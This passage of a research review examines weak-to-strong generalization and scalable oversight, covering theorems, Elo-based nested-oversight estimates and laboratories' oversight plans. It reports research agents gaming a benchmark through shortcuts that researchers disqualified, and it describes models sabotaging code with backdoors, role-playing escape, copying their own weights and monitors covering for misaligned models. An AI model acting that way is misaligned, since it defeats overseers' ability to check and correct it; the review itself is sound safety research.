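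| The same with a confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Student after contrastive training | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Plain training brought the Qwen student down almost to its teacher's level and the Llama student well below its teacher's. For Qwen, PGR would be slightly positive as long as the ceiling is above the teacher, so it would not show that the student fell nearly 12 points from where it started.

The contrastive results are much better, but the teacher, though smaller, probably performed at least as well as the student when the student began training. With ordinary preference training, the small models scored 37.8 and 29.6 on the same tests, more than the larger students scored at the start.

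The study also varied the sizes of the two models. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a teacher of the same size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. This supports the view that supervision is more effective when the gap is narrower, although the best result came from models with no size gap.

It also found that going from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters helped more than going from 1.5 billion to 3 billion, which it attributes to larger students making better use of the teacher's signals. The teacher was also larger in that comparison, so either model's size could explain the difference. These results are gains in win rate, not PGR, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

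### Agents searching for a higher PGR

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) describes nine agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that searched for training methods that would raise PGR. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, the kind of task on which plain training had done worst in 2023.

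Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

That result shows that some method can recover nearly the whole gap for this pair of models. It doesn't show that a developer without correct answers could identify that method, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and each time received a PGR score calculated from correct answers.

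The agents also found ways to score well without using the teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. Another ran programs against tests to see which were correct. The researchers disqualified these entries.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results for two of the methods on other tasks. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relies heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code.

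The study used the same teacher and student throughout, chosen because the gap between them was substantial, the teacher did better than guessing, and both models were small enough for quick experiments. It therefore doesn't show how PGR would change with a weaker teacher or a stronger student. Each training run took less than two hours, so repeating the best methods with several other pairs would be a quick way to find out.

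The researchers tried one of the better methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the student's initial preference, and corrects the labels before training. It had reached 0.78 on the original pair, but on Claude Sonnet 4 it improved the result by only half a point, which could be chance. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, though Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would have helped.

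## Why a student outperforms its weak teacher, and when it copies the teacher's errors

Weak-to-strong training rewards a student for agreeing with its teacher even when the teacher is wrong, so a student that fitted every label would repeat every mistake. Burns and colleagues proposed that the labels only draw out what the student already knows, but this doesn't explain why the student avoids copying the teacher's errors, or when it would start copying them. Several groups have since proved theorems about these questions, mostly for models simple enough to analyse exactly.

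### Mistakes that are hard to copy

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who knows the language's grammar can't predict where the typos will appear, so they learn roughly what a corrected edition would teach them.

Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024, according to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025). The student outperforms its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher labels 99 of 100 similar cat pictures "cat" and the other one "dog". If the student has to treat similar pictures alike, it can match the wrong label only by getting some of the other 99 wrong, which adds more disagreements with the teacher's labels than it removes.

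### The gain and the misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on the improvement. They call the difference between the trained student's answers and its teacher's labels the misfit. For numerical predictions scored by mean squared error, they prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

So the student improves on its teacher by at least the amount by which it fails to imitate it.

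Suppose a shop charges $10 per kilogram. The teacher prices a 1 kg bag at $15 and a 2 kg bag at $20. The student can only learn a single price per kilogram, and $11 fits the teacher's prices best.

| Comparison | 1 kg bag | 2 kg bag | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and truth | $15 and $10 | $20 and $20 | 12.5 |
| Student and teacher (the misfit) | $11 and $15 | $22 and $20 | 10 |
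| Student and truth | $11 and $10 | $22 and $20 | 2.5 |

The student's error is 10 lower than the teacher's, which equals the misfit. If the teacher's labels had been $11 and $22, the student would have copied both perfectly and gained nothing, because a slightly higher price per kilogram would produce the same labels.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The student picks the function closest to the teacher's from the set of functions it can learn. Suppose that set contains the truth and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Then the lines from the student's function to the teacher's and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Linear functions of fixed features form a convex set, so the proof applies when a developer retrains only the last layer of a network.

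Unlike PGR, misfit can be measured without knowing any correct answers, but it only measures disagreement between student and teacher. Suppose the shop gives a bulk discount, and $15 and $20 are the right prices after all. The student would still learn $11 per kilogram and the misfit would still be 10, but the student would be worse than its teacher by 10.

Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal in simulations by letting the better model teach the worse one. The reversal also occurred when they kept the larger network as the student but gave both networks very little pretraining data. The smaller network then learned the more useful features, so the larger one was not the stronger model in the sense the theorem requires.

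When the student can only approximate the truth, or sees a limited number of labels, the bound includes extra error terms. These were noticeable in a test on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, where the students' errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the simple formula allows. The formula still helped choose among eight students trained by different teachers, since the student with the lowest predicted error was also the most accurate. However, the prediction includes the teacher's error, and measuring that requires correct answers.

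### Extending the result to classification

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models. Since the set of functions a real model can learn is often not convex, the paper also analyses students that blend k models. The result for these students includes an extra error term that shrinks as k grows.

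Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither convexity nor a student that can represent the truth. They average over repeated training runs and obtain

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε.

The term ε is zero if the student's answers match the average answers of all the teachers that could have produced that student. Mistakes that would change if the teacher were retrained on different data tend to cancel in this average. A mistake that every version of the teacher makes stays in the average, and the student inherits it. The same would presumably be true of mistakes that most people share.

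Aiming for a large misfit isn't enough, because a student that answers nonsense also has a large misfit, along with a large ε. Xu and colleagues give an example in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, where ε approaches zero as the student grows but the misfit does not, so a large enough student is certain to outperform its teacher.

### Stopping before the student learns the errors

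Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, show that a student can outperform its teacher through size alone, without pretraining. Their models are two-layer networks with a fixed, random lower layer, so training adjusts only the upper layer. The teacher has few units and trains on unlimited correct data. The student has many more units but trains only on the teacher's answers. The paper scales the squared loss so that a model that always answers zero scores 1.

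Such a student learns some patterns in the teacher's answers much faster than others. After training for time t, a very wide student has copied a share

1 − e^(−λt)

of each pattern, where λ is high for patterns that are prominent in the student's features. The student gains when the truth lies in prominent patterns and most of the teacher's error lies in faint ones.

For example, suppose the teacher has learned 0.9 of the true pattern (λ = 1) and 0.3 of a false pattern (λ = 0.01). Its loss is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10.

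| Training time | Share of the teacher's true pattern copied | Share of its false pattern copied | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.186 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.011 |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.024 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.099 |

At time 5 the student's loss is about a ninth of its teacher's. By time 500 the student has copied nearly all of the false pattern and lost almost all of its advantage. As in Burns and colleagues' experiments, finding the best time to stop training requires correct answers.

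*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same kind of filtering in linear regression when both models learn from one example at a time. In this analysis, the filtering can help even a student with the same capacity as its teacher.

### The quadratic limit

Even with perfect timing, the student in the table has a loss of about 0.01. It can drop the false pattern, but it can't learn the tenth of the true pattern that its teacher missed, which adds a loss of 0.1² = 0.01.

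Medvedev and colleagues prove that this limit is general. If L_T is the teacher's loss and L_S the student's, then

L_S ≥ ¼ × (√(1 + 3L_T) − √(1 − L_T))² ≥ ¾ × L_T².

Ignoring constants, the student's loss can't fall below the square of the teacher's. A teacher loss of 0.1 allows a student loss of about 0.01, but a teacher loss of 0.5 allows only about 0.25. The full formula gives slightly lower minimums:

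| Teacher's loss | Its square | Lowest possible student loss | Most of the teacher's loss that a student can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 28% |

Students can come close to this limit. In simulations, the student's loss was about 1.12 × L_T^2.03 with linear units and about 1.18 × L_T^1.85 with ReLU units.

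The limit applies to students with any features, including pretrained ones, as long as training starts from a model that always answers zero. It doesn't apply if training starts from a pretrained model that already has its own answers. Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a teacher who speaks no Chinese showing a Chinese speaker how to pronounce Chinese colleagues' names. Developers normally fine-tune language models that are already pretrained, so a real student may do better than the limit, but only because of what it knew beforehand.

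Bootstrapping, in which each student teaches the next, has a looser limit. If the first teacher's loss is 0.5, the last student's loss can't fall below about 0.09, compared with 0.19 for a single step. The limit exists because a poor teacher's answers are too small, and no student in the chain gives larger answers, on average, than the one before it.

### How many labels are too many

Some students fit all of their teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new cases, which statisticians call benign overfitting. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) studies a yes-or-no task in which the student could imitate its teacher perfectly. As the problem grows, the teacher's accuracy falls toward that of a coin flip. The student's accuracy does the same if it trains on too few of the teacher's labels, but becomes almost perfect if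 it trains on enough of them. In some cases, the student learns the task from many of these almost random labels even though it would have done no better than chance if trained on the smaller set of correct labels used to train the teacher.

This result is consistent with the quadratic limit, which rules out a near-perfect student with a near-useless teacher, because the limit measures squared loss and the result measures accuracy. If the right answer is +1 and the student outputs +0.1, its squared loss is high, but its yes-or-no answer is correct. A student whose outputs are all too close to zero can therefore be accurate while its squared loss stays close to 1. Wu and Sahai also assume that the pattern behind the right answers is more prominent in the student's features than in the teacher's.

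Oh and colleagues analyse a student that can learn new features, using artificial data modelled on images. In their illustration, a dog's face is an easy clue and its tail is a hard one. The teacher can use faces but has to guess when a picture shows only a tail. If 10% of pictures are like that, the teacher gets at least 5% of all pictures wrong. But it correctly labels pictures that show both a face and a tail, and from those the student can learn to recognise a dog by its tail.

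When training data is scarce, the student fits all the labels, and the amount of data determines whether this overfitting is benign or harmful. When data is plentiful, the student reaches almost perfect accuracy early in training, while its predictions still differ from many of the teacher's wrong labels. In experiments, when the student was trained until it matched those labels too, its accuracy fell back close to the teacher's.

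*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives exact boundaries for students that always train to completion. In its simplest model, the teacher and student are identical linear models, and the teacher learned from noisy data. In one simulation with 400 dimensions, the student did worse than its teacher when it had fewer than about 17 teacher labels and better when it had more. The advantage disappeared at 400 labels, because that many labels completely determine the teacher's function and the student becomes an exact copy.

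In a second model, the student has more features than the teacher. The following ranges come from applying the paper's formulas to one of its test cases, where 20 of 400 dimensions matter for the right answer and the teacher has 16 features.

| Student's features | Number of teacher labels with which the student outperforms its teacher |
|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | None |
| 320 | About 45 to 143, and again above about 650 |
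| 800 | About 41 to 387 |

The 320-feature student can gain even from unlimited labels because it doesn't have enough features to reproduce its teacher exactly. The 800-feature student has enough, so with more than 400 labels it copies the teacher and never recovers its advantage, but before that it gains over a much wider range of label counts. The top row is a rare example of a minimum gap, since a student needs more than 24 features to improve on a teacher with 16.

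### A student strong enough to model its teacher

The LessWrong essay argues that weak-to-strong generalization must eventually fail as the gap widens. A very strong student could model everything about a very weak teacher, including its errors. The student could then predict those errors, which it couldn't do if they were like random typos, so it would fit the teacher's labels best by imitating the teacher.

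The student may have to be far stronger than the teacher to copy its errors. The essay compares this to faithfully reproducing an old video game console on a modern computer, which takes a much more powerful machine than the console itself. The essay nevertheless concludes that the method "clearly falls apart at some point", at least with enough training data.

That condition about data is essential. The 800-feature student becomes an exact copy only once it has more than 400 labels. In theory, Medvedev and colleagues' student can be infinitely wide and still outperform its teacher if training stops early enough. Wu and Sahai's student can represent its teacher perfectly, and additional labels help it. In Xu and colleagues' regression example, a larger student is safer. These theorems therefore don't support the claim that a wide gap is enough to cause failure. The student also needs enough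 labels and enough training to copy the teacher's errors.

The argument is stronger for students that have already seen their teacher's mistakes. The essay points out that imitation becomes easy if the strong model's pretraining data included text from the weak model. Burns and colleagues worried about the same problem with human errors. In the early-stopping example, this earlier exposure would mean raising λ for the false pattern from 0.01 to 1. The student would then learn both patterns at the same speed, and its loss would not fall below its teacher's 0.10 no matter when training stopped. None of the theorems estimates how prominent human errors are in the features of a real language model.

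When the gap is wide, the student could also fail because the teacher is too weak. Where the quadratic limit applies, a teacher with a loss close to 1 produces a student with a loss close to 1, whether or not the student copies the teacher's errors.

To reduce copying, the essay proposes limiting the total influence of the teacher's labels, so that each new label counts for less than the one before. This resembles early stopping and has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide how much to trust the teacher's labels. The essay doesn't claim that this limit would produce superhuman performance.

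### Turning the limits into a gap between real models

The theorems express their limits in several different quantities:

| Source | Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Misfit | No guaranteed gain when the misfit is zero |
| Medvedev and colleagues | Teacher's squared loss | Student's loss is at least ¾ of its square |
| Wu and Sahai | Number of teacher labels | Too few leave the student guessing |
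| Oh and colleagues | Amount of data and training time | Harmful overfitting with too little data; overtraining removes the gain |
| *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Number of labels and student's features, relative to the problem's dimensions | An exact copy when both exceed the dimensions |

Only the last of these depends directly on the student's size, and even then the point at which the student becomes a copy of its teacher depends on the problem's dimensions, not the teacher's size. The quadratic limit sets a minimum standard for the teacher, regardless of the student's ability. For example, a developer who needs a student loss of 0.01 needs a teacher whose loss is at most about 0.10.

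To estimate the gap between two real models from these results, researchers would need to know how the teacher's errors appear in the student's features, and how quickly the student learns those errors compared with the truth. They would also need to know what corresponds to the linear models' "dimensions" in a language model, which has billions of parameters but may use far fewer directions to learn a particular task.

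A more direct experiment would use a task with an answer key, keep one teacher, and independently vary the student's size, the number of labels and the length of training. If larger students start copying errors after fewer labels or less training, the results would show where copying begins for each student size on that task. If they don't, the argument from a very strong student would be much weaker at those sizes.

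One advantage of teacher loss and misfit over compute is that they also apply to human teachers. Researchers can measure how often people's labels are wrong on questions with known answers, and how often a student trained on those labels disagrees with them.

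## Oversight success as a function of the Elo gap

Engels and colleagues try to calculate how well one particular model would supervise another, which the theorems about weak-to-strong training give no way to do. They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the overseen model wins, and predict the winner from the two models' Elo ratings.

If E_G is the overseer's rating at the game and E_H is the overseen model's, the overseer's chance of winning is

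p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer with the same Elo rating as its opponent wins half its games. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins 9%, and one rated 800 points lower wins 1%.

The researchers paired every overseer with every overseen model and chose the ratings that best fitted the results. Each model has two ratings per game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight, because it may be better at one than the other.

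### From general rating to skill at one game

To make predictions about models that have never played a game, Engels and colleagues estimate skill at the game from the Chatbot Arena rating, g. Their line with a flat stretch at each end has this form:

- skill = E₁ when g is at or below g₁
- skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- skill = E₂ when g is at or above g₂

Between the two plateaus, the slope α is the gain in skill at the game for each point of general rating. With a slope of 0.5, a model that is 400 points better in general is 200 points better at the game. Overseeing and evading have separate curves, so they can have different slopes.

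The researchers saw the whole curve in a simple counting game. Two players take turns saying one to four consecutive numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. The weakest models often broke the rules, mid-range models played better the higher their general rating, and the strongest played perfectly. For the oversight games, the researchers kept a plateau only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter. In their forecasts for wide gaps, they assume that no model reaches a plateau.

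### Better judges and better debaters

In the debate game, the overseer is the judge, who decides after three rounds of argument. On two of the four question sets, QuALITY and BoolQ, the judge cannot see the article the debaters are arguing about. The main results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. TruthfulQA has no article to hide, so its results depend more on differences in ability.

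Judges with higher general ratings picked the correct side more often, while the debaters' skill at misleading them stayed about the same. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and on a set of logic questions, though the logic results were noisier. On BoolQ, neither better judges nor better debaters made much difference. Each set contributed only 20 questions.

Engels and colleagues find the flat line promising because it suggests that a good overseer could stay effective against extremely persuasive debaters. The flat line is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because each result pairs one judge model with one debater model, which argues both sides. A more capable debater model makes both the true and false sides more persuasive, and the two improvements can cancel out.

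*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measures persuasiveness by rating debaters against each other in front of a fixed judge. According to the paper, models argue more persuasively for what they already believe. A debate may therefore favour the side the model believes, even when that belief is false.

The flat line also makes the gap a poor predictor of oversight success. Suppose a judge's debate skill rises one point for each point of general rating, while debaters' skill doesn't change. A judge rated 1,100 is right half the time when judging debaters rated 1,500. A judge rated 1,500 is right 91% of the time when judging debaters rated 1,900, although the gap is still 400 points. The judge's level determines the result, much as in Irving and Askell's idea of a threshold of judging ability.

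### Nested oversight

Nested oversight divides a wide gap into several narrower steps, as iterated amplification and bootstrapping do. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The calculation requires every step to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Oversight is more likely to succeed across a narrower gap, but each extra step adds another chance to fail.

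Let D be the general gap between the first overseer and the final model, and S the gap in their skill at the game. If both slopes are 1 and the n steps are equally wide, the chance that every step succeeds is

P = 1 / [1 + 10^((S − D + D/n)/400)]ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to a general gap of 400 points.

| Game-skill gap | Steps | Overseer's chance at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
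|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 400 | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 400 | 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 400 | 3 | 31.7% | 3.2% |

A game-skill gap of 0 means that the final model is no better at evading oversight than the first overseer is at overseeing, even though its general rating is 400 Elo points higher. Such a game strongly favours overseers, since an overseer would beat a model with the same general rating 91% of the time. Smaller steps between overseer and model can therefore improve oversight. Two steps give the highest chance of success, and adding a third lowers it.

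With a game-skill gap of 400, a model and an overseer of equal general rating are evenly matched. Smaller steps can raise the overseer's chance of winning each step towards 50% but never above it, and multiplying these chances across steps lowers the overall chance of success. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case. Nested oversight therefore extends the capability gap that a game can handle only if the game already favours overseers.

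When a game very heavily favours overseers, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of general Elo gap, or nine steps for a 1,500-point gap. The analysis covers only steps of equal width, and uneven ones might do better.

If the game-skill gap stays at 0 while the general gap doubles to 800, the best chance of success rises from 57.7% to about 88% with five steps. The game must favour overseers even more for the final model to be 800 points better in general and still no better at the game. The result doesn't mean that a more capable model is easier to oversee, because in any one game with rising slopes, a wider general gap also widens the skill gap.

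### The success rates at 400 points

Engels and colleagues then used the slopes and starting levels they had measured in each game to estimate how often oversight succeeds with the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 Elo points. Their estimates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (villagers try to identify a hidden killer), 10.0% for Backdoor Code (a reviewer looks for sabotage in a program) and 9.4% for Wargames (a monitor tries to stop a role-played escape from an AI company). These figures are from the conference abstract. The text of the paper gives 51.4% for debate and 9.8% for Wargames.

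Debate's 51.7% success rate is far higher than the other three, and a summary from IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, calls debate "workable" and the others not. But if the 51.7% describes a single debate, the judge is barely better than a coin flip, which picks the right side half the time. On a set of 20 questions, the difference would be about a third of one question.

The estimate may instead cover two steps, since the best number of steps in this game increases with the gap. Each judge would then be right about 72% of the time, well above guessing, but the whole chain would still fail in nearly half of cases.

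The study also never tested a 400-point gap. Its models ranged in Elo from 1,103 (a small Llama model) to 1,377 (a version of GPT-4o), so the widest gap was 274 points. Estimates for larger gaps come from extending straight lines. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models did not clearly win more than half of their games against the weakest overseers, yet the extended lines give overseers only a 10.0% chance of winning at 400 points. A modest bend in either line would change that figure a lot.

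The abstract reports that debate success keeps falling as the gap widens, but the reason is not obvious. If the debaters' fitted line were perfectly flat, a fixed judge would do equally well against a debater of any rating. The decline must come either from a slight upward slope in that line or from comparing weaker judges with a fixed debater.

### Choosing a threshold on the curve

Oversight success falls gradually as the Elo gap widens, so the widest acceptable gap depends on how much risk a developer will take. The following figures are calculated with the formula above for the game in which an overseer beats a model of equal general rating 91% of the time.

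| Success rate the developer requires | Widest general gap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 20 points | 1 |
| 80% | about 160 points | 1 |
| 50% | about 500 points | 3 |
| 25% | about 1,000 points | 5 |

A developer who required 95% could not use this game at all, even for a model no more capable than the overseer.

Engels and colleagues compare oversight with nuclear reactors, for which US rules require the chance of core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. An overseer would need to be about 1,600 Elo points better at the game than the model it oversees to fail only once in 10,000 games. None of the four games comes near that failure rate at a 400-point gap.

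The acceptable failure rate also depends on how many generations of models a developer has to oversee. If each generation brings a separate 5% chance of losing control, the chance of having kept control drops below half by the fourteenth. Engels and colleagues propose measuring this as a "control half-life".

In a post about the study, Engels and colleagues come nearest to naming a failure point, noting that success "quickly decays to 0" in their games beyond a gap of around 1,000 Elo points. Research on oversight rarely states a gap on a named scale. This one is more than three times as wide as any gap they tested, and it applies to four games with particular rules.

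The Elo ratings cannot be used to identify the gap beyond which an overseer would do as well without the oversight method. They come only from games between overseers and overseen models, so they include no score for a judge who answers the question without a debate.

### Weaknesses and later work

Engels and colleagues told their models to be deceptive but did not train them to be, and could not have trained most of the stronger ones, which are proprietary. They acknowledge that relying on instructions may understate what a truly adversarial model could do, and the experiments on training against a fixed judge support this concern.

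The evasion rating also measures different things in different games. In Backdoor Code, models with higher general ratings won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding them from the reviewer. Once nearly every model can write a working backdoor, that source of improvement runs out, and the steep line behind the 10.0% estimate might level off. In Wargames, a model only has to describe an escape that a third model, the narrator, judges convincing, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from the high escape rate.

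The researchers suspect that a few models fell far from the curve in the counting game because Chatbot Arena voters had overrated them. General ability may also be a poor predictor of oversight skill on some tasks. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no clear relation between the general capability of nine models and how far they fell short as safety monitors, but a sample that small would have revealed only a strong relation.

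According to *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), the central limitation of Elo ratings is that they assume transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out that the ratings predict nothing in games like rock-paper-scissors. Oversight could easily be intransitive too. Suppose overseer A always catches model X and never catches model Y, while overseer B does the reverse. All four have the same record, so they get equal ratings, and the formula predicts a 50% chance for every pairing although every result is certain.

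Multiplying the success rates of each step in nested oversight assumes that the steps are independent. Two steps with a 76% chance each would then both succeed 57.7% of the time, but the true figure could be anywhere from 52% to 76%, depending on how the failures overlap. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems may make more correlated errors than people do, because they share weights, data and training methods. If both overseers tend to fail on the same questions, the chain succeeds more often than the product of the success rates. The same correlation makes extra checks within a step less useful, as it does with juries.

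A more basic problem is that Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps. A judge who picks the right side of a debate has learned the answer to one question. The game does not make the debater a trustworthy overseer for the next step, but the calculation assumes that it becomes one. They acknowledge that their games do not extend directly to several steps, and suggest training each model on the judgements of the one before, as Burns and colleagues did with chess puzzles.

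Later papers have mostly cited the framework without testing it. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between unequal models, repeats the finding that success falls below 52% at a 400-point gap as background to its experiments. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) objects that the relationships are empirical and that there is no theory of how to allocate oversight. This objection is only partly fair. The framework does calculate how many steps to use, but it doesn't help a developer decide which outputs to check when there are too many to review.

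New measurements would be more useful than further theory. Engels and colleagues leave open whether scalable oversight will work in practice, because that depends on the slopes and starting levels for the methods developers plan to use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so for now those numbers would have to come from experiments.

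## The capability range stated in laboratories' oversight plans

Several laboratories have published plans for supervising models more capable than people. The plans differ in how capable the model may become, who or what oversees it, and what would make the developer stop. They describe the model in much more detail than the capability gap between it and its overseer.

### A ceiling on the model or a limit on the gap

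An oversight plan can cover models up to a fixed capability ceiling, such as the level of the best human chemists, or up to a maximum gap above their overseer, such as 100 Elo points.

Suppose a plan uses the chemistry ceiling and the model is as capable as a top chemist. The gap is close to zero if another top chemist checks the model's work and very wide if a first-year student does, but the plan covers both cases. A model far beyond any chemist would exceed the ceiling even if its overseer were an AI system almost as capable as the model.

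Ceilings based on human ability can also hide a gap between model and supervisor, because no one is an expert in everything. A model as good as the best lawyers, doctors and programmers is within such a ceiling but well ahead of any one person who has to judge its work in all three fields. Several specialists could share the job if they had time to read everything the model produced.

### OpenAI's automated alignment researcher

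In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a project to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the project. OpenAI set a four-year deadline and committed 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The plan was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence.

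"Human-level" was an upper limit on the capability of the first system only. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to align a system about as smart as the smartest alignment researchers, not one vastly smarter. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, another podcast interview from 2023, he explained that no AI system would match people equally well at every task. Language models at the time knew more facts than anyone but were bad at arithmetic. He therefore expected OpenAI to hand tasks over to AI one type at a time, while people concentrated on the rest.

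Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which could multiply a team's output by 100 or 1,000. The capability ceiling does not limit the resulting gap between how much work AI produces and how much people can check. Suppose a team can carefully check 100 experiments a month. If automated researchers run 100,000, the team can check only one in a thousand, even if each experiment is as easy to understand as before. Leike acknowledged that people could not give detailed feedback on the work of what might amount to millions of virtual researchers.

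His solution was to give the human overseers AI assistants, as in recursive reward modelling, which he had helped to develop. That method relies on evaluation being easier than generation, which he believed was also true of alignment research.

Leike also proposed a way to tell whether a model was too capable to use for alignment research. OpenAI would compare how much the model helped with that research against its dangerous skills. These included lying consistently, copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's systems, and persuading an engineer to copy them out. Ideally, a model would become very useful before it became good at any of these.

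Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that an alignment researcher has to be creative, plan ahead and understand how AI systems go wrong, so the useful and dangerous skills might appear together. Leike replied that which skills appear first is an empirical question. He said a model could be useful on small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, without pursuing long-term goals. He was willing to make the system less capable if that made it easier to trust, because it would not have to compete with commercial products.

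Breaking the work into small tasks narrows the gap if people can judge each task. But as Filan pointed out, choosing the next experiment well depends on the aim of the whole research programme. A developer that compares useful and dangerous skills must still choose a cut-off, since a capable model will probably have some of both.

The plan set no upper limit on capability after the first stage. The automated researcher would work out how to align a better version of itself, which would then align its own successor. This resembles the nested oversight that Engels and colleagues later analysed. Leike expected superintelligence itself to require quite different methods, perhaps including formal verification, and he did not think anyone knew what they would look like.

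Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Inkeybit, an anonymous blog, quotes Leike as writing that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities "for a long time". In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's current chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), still treats building an automated AI researcher as urgent and wants the company to work with it on alignment.

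OpenAI is still a long way from 99% automation. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours (Fortune, 2026). Very little of the work that researchers handed over to agents was high-level planning. These figures do not translate directly into a percentage of tasks automated. Even so, each researcher already has more to oversee, because the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August 2026.

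### "Moderately stronger" systems at Google DeepMind

Shah and colleagues plan for Exceptional AGI, which they define as a system that "matches or exceeds" the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is a minimum, because a system that outperformed everyone would also meet the definition. They limit the upper end of the range by deferring new risks from superintelligence, which they expect to have abilities that their approach does not address.

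The plan covers models with concepts that unaided people do not easily understand. Shah and colleagues argue that an overseer has enough advantages to supervise a system with "moderately stronger capabilities or concepts", even if the same methods would fail with a superintelligence. This sets a limit on the gap between the model and its overseer. But "moderately" has no unit, so a developer could not use it to decide whether a model 200 Elo points above its overseer was within range.

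Under these plans, oversight should be as good as the judgement of a person who understood all the reasons behind the model's output and had unlimited ability to reflect on them. Suppose a model recommends a supplier because the contract will be hard to cancel, and the overseer approves because the price is low. The oversight falls short of this standard if the overseer would have objected after learning the model's real reason.

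This standard is close to Barnes's aim of an overseer that knows everything the model knows, and it stays the same however wide the gap becomes. Researchers can't measure it directly because no such person exists, so they have to use substitutes, such as questions with known answers.

Shah and colleagues would approach the standard by using the AI system to help supervise itself, for example through debate. If people turned out to be biased even on simple questions, researchers could try to model the bias and correct for it.

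Running the best available monitor on every output would cost too much. In everyday use, a cheap monitor would check everything and pass the most suspicious cases to a more capable one. The capability gap between monitor and monitored model then differs at each level. If the cheap monitor passes on 90% of harmful outputs and the expensive one recognises 95% of those it receives, together they catch 85.5%. Even a perfect second monitor would raise this only to 90%. A limit on the gap would therefore have to apply to the cheap monitor as well as to the best one available.

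The same distinction affects the safety cases that the plan describes. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, which depends on a limit to the model's capabilities. In a supervision case, the developer argues that it would notice harmful outputs and step in. This depends on how well the overseers can supervise the model, and the argument has to hold even if AI monitors are misaligned and cover for the model. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought that inability cases might soon stop applying, in which case a developer would need evidence about the overseers as well as the model.

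They would have red teams test whether their assumptions still hold by trying to disprove them. They also name one ability to watch, learning new skills on the spot. They set aside goal drift, in which a model reasons its way to new concepts while in use and its goals change as a result, partly because models seemed poor at such learning. They cited ARC-AGI, a benchmark designed to be easy for people and hard for AI.

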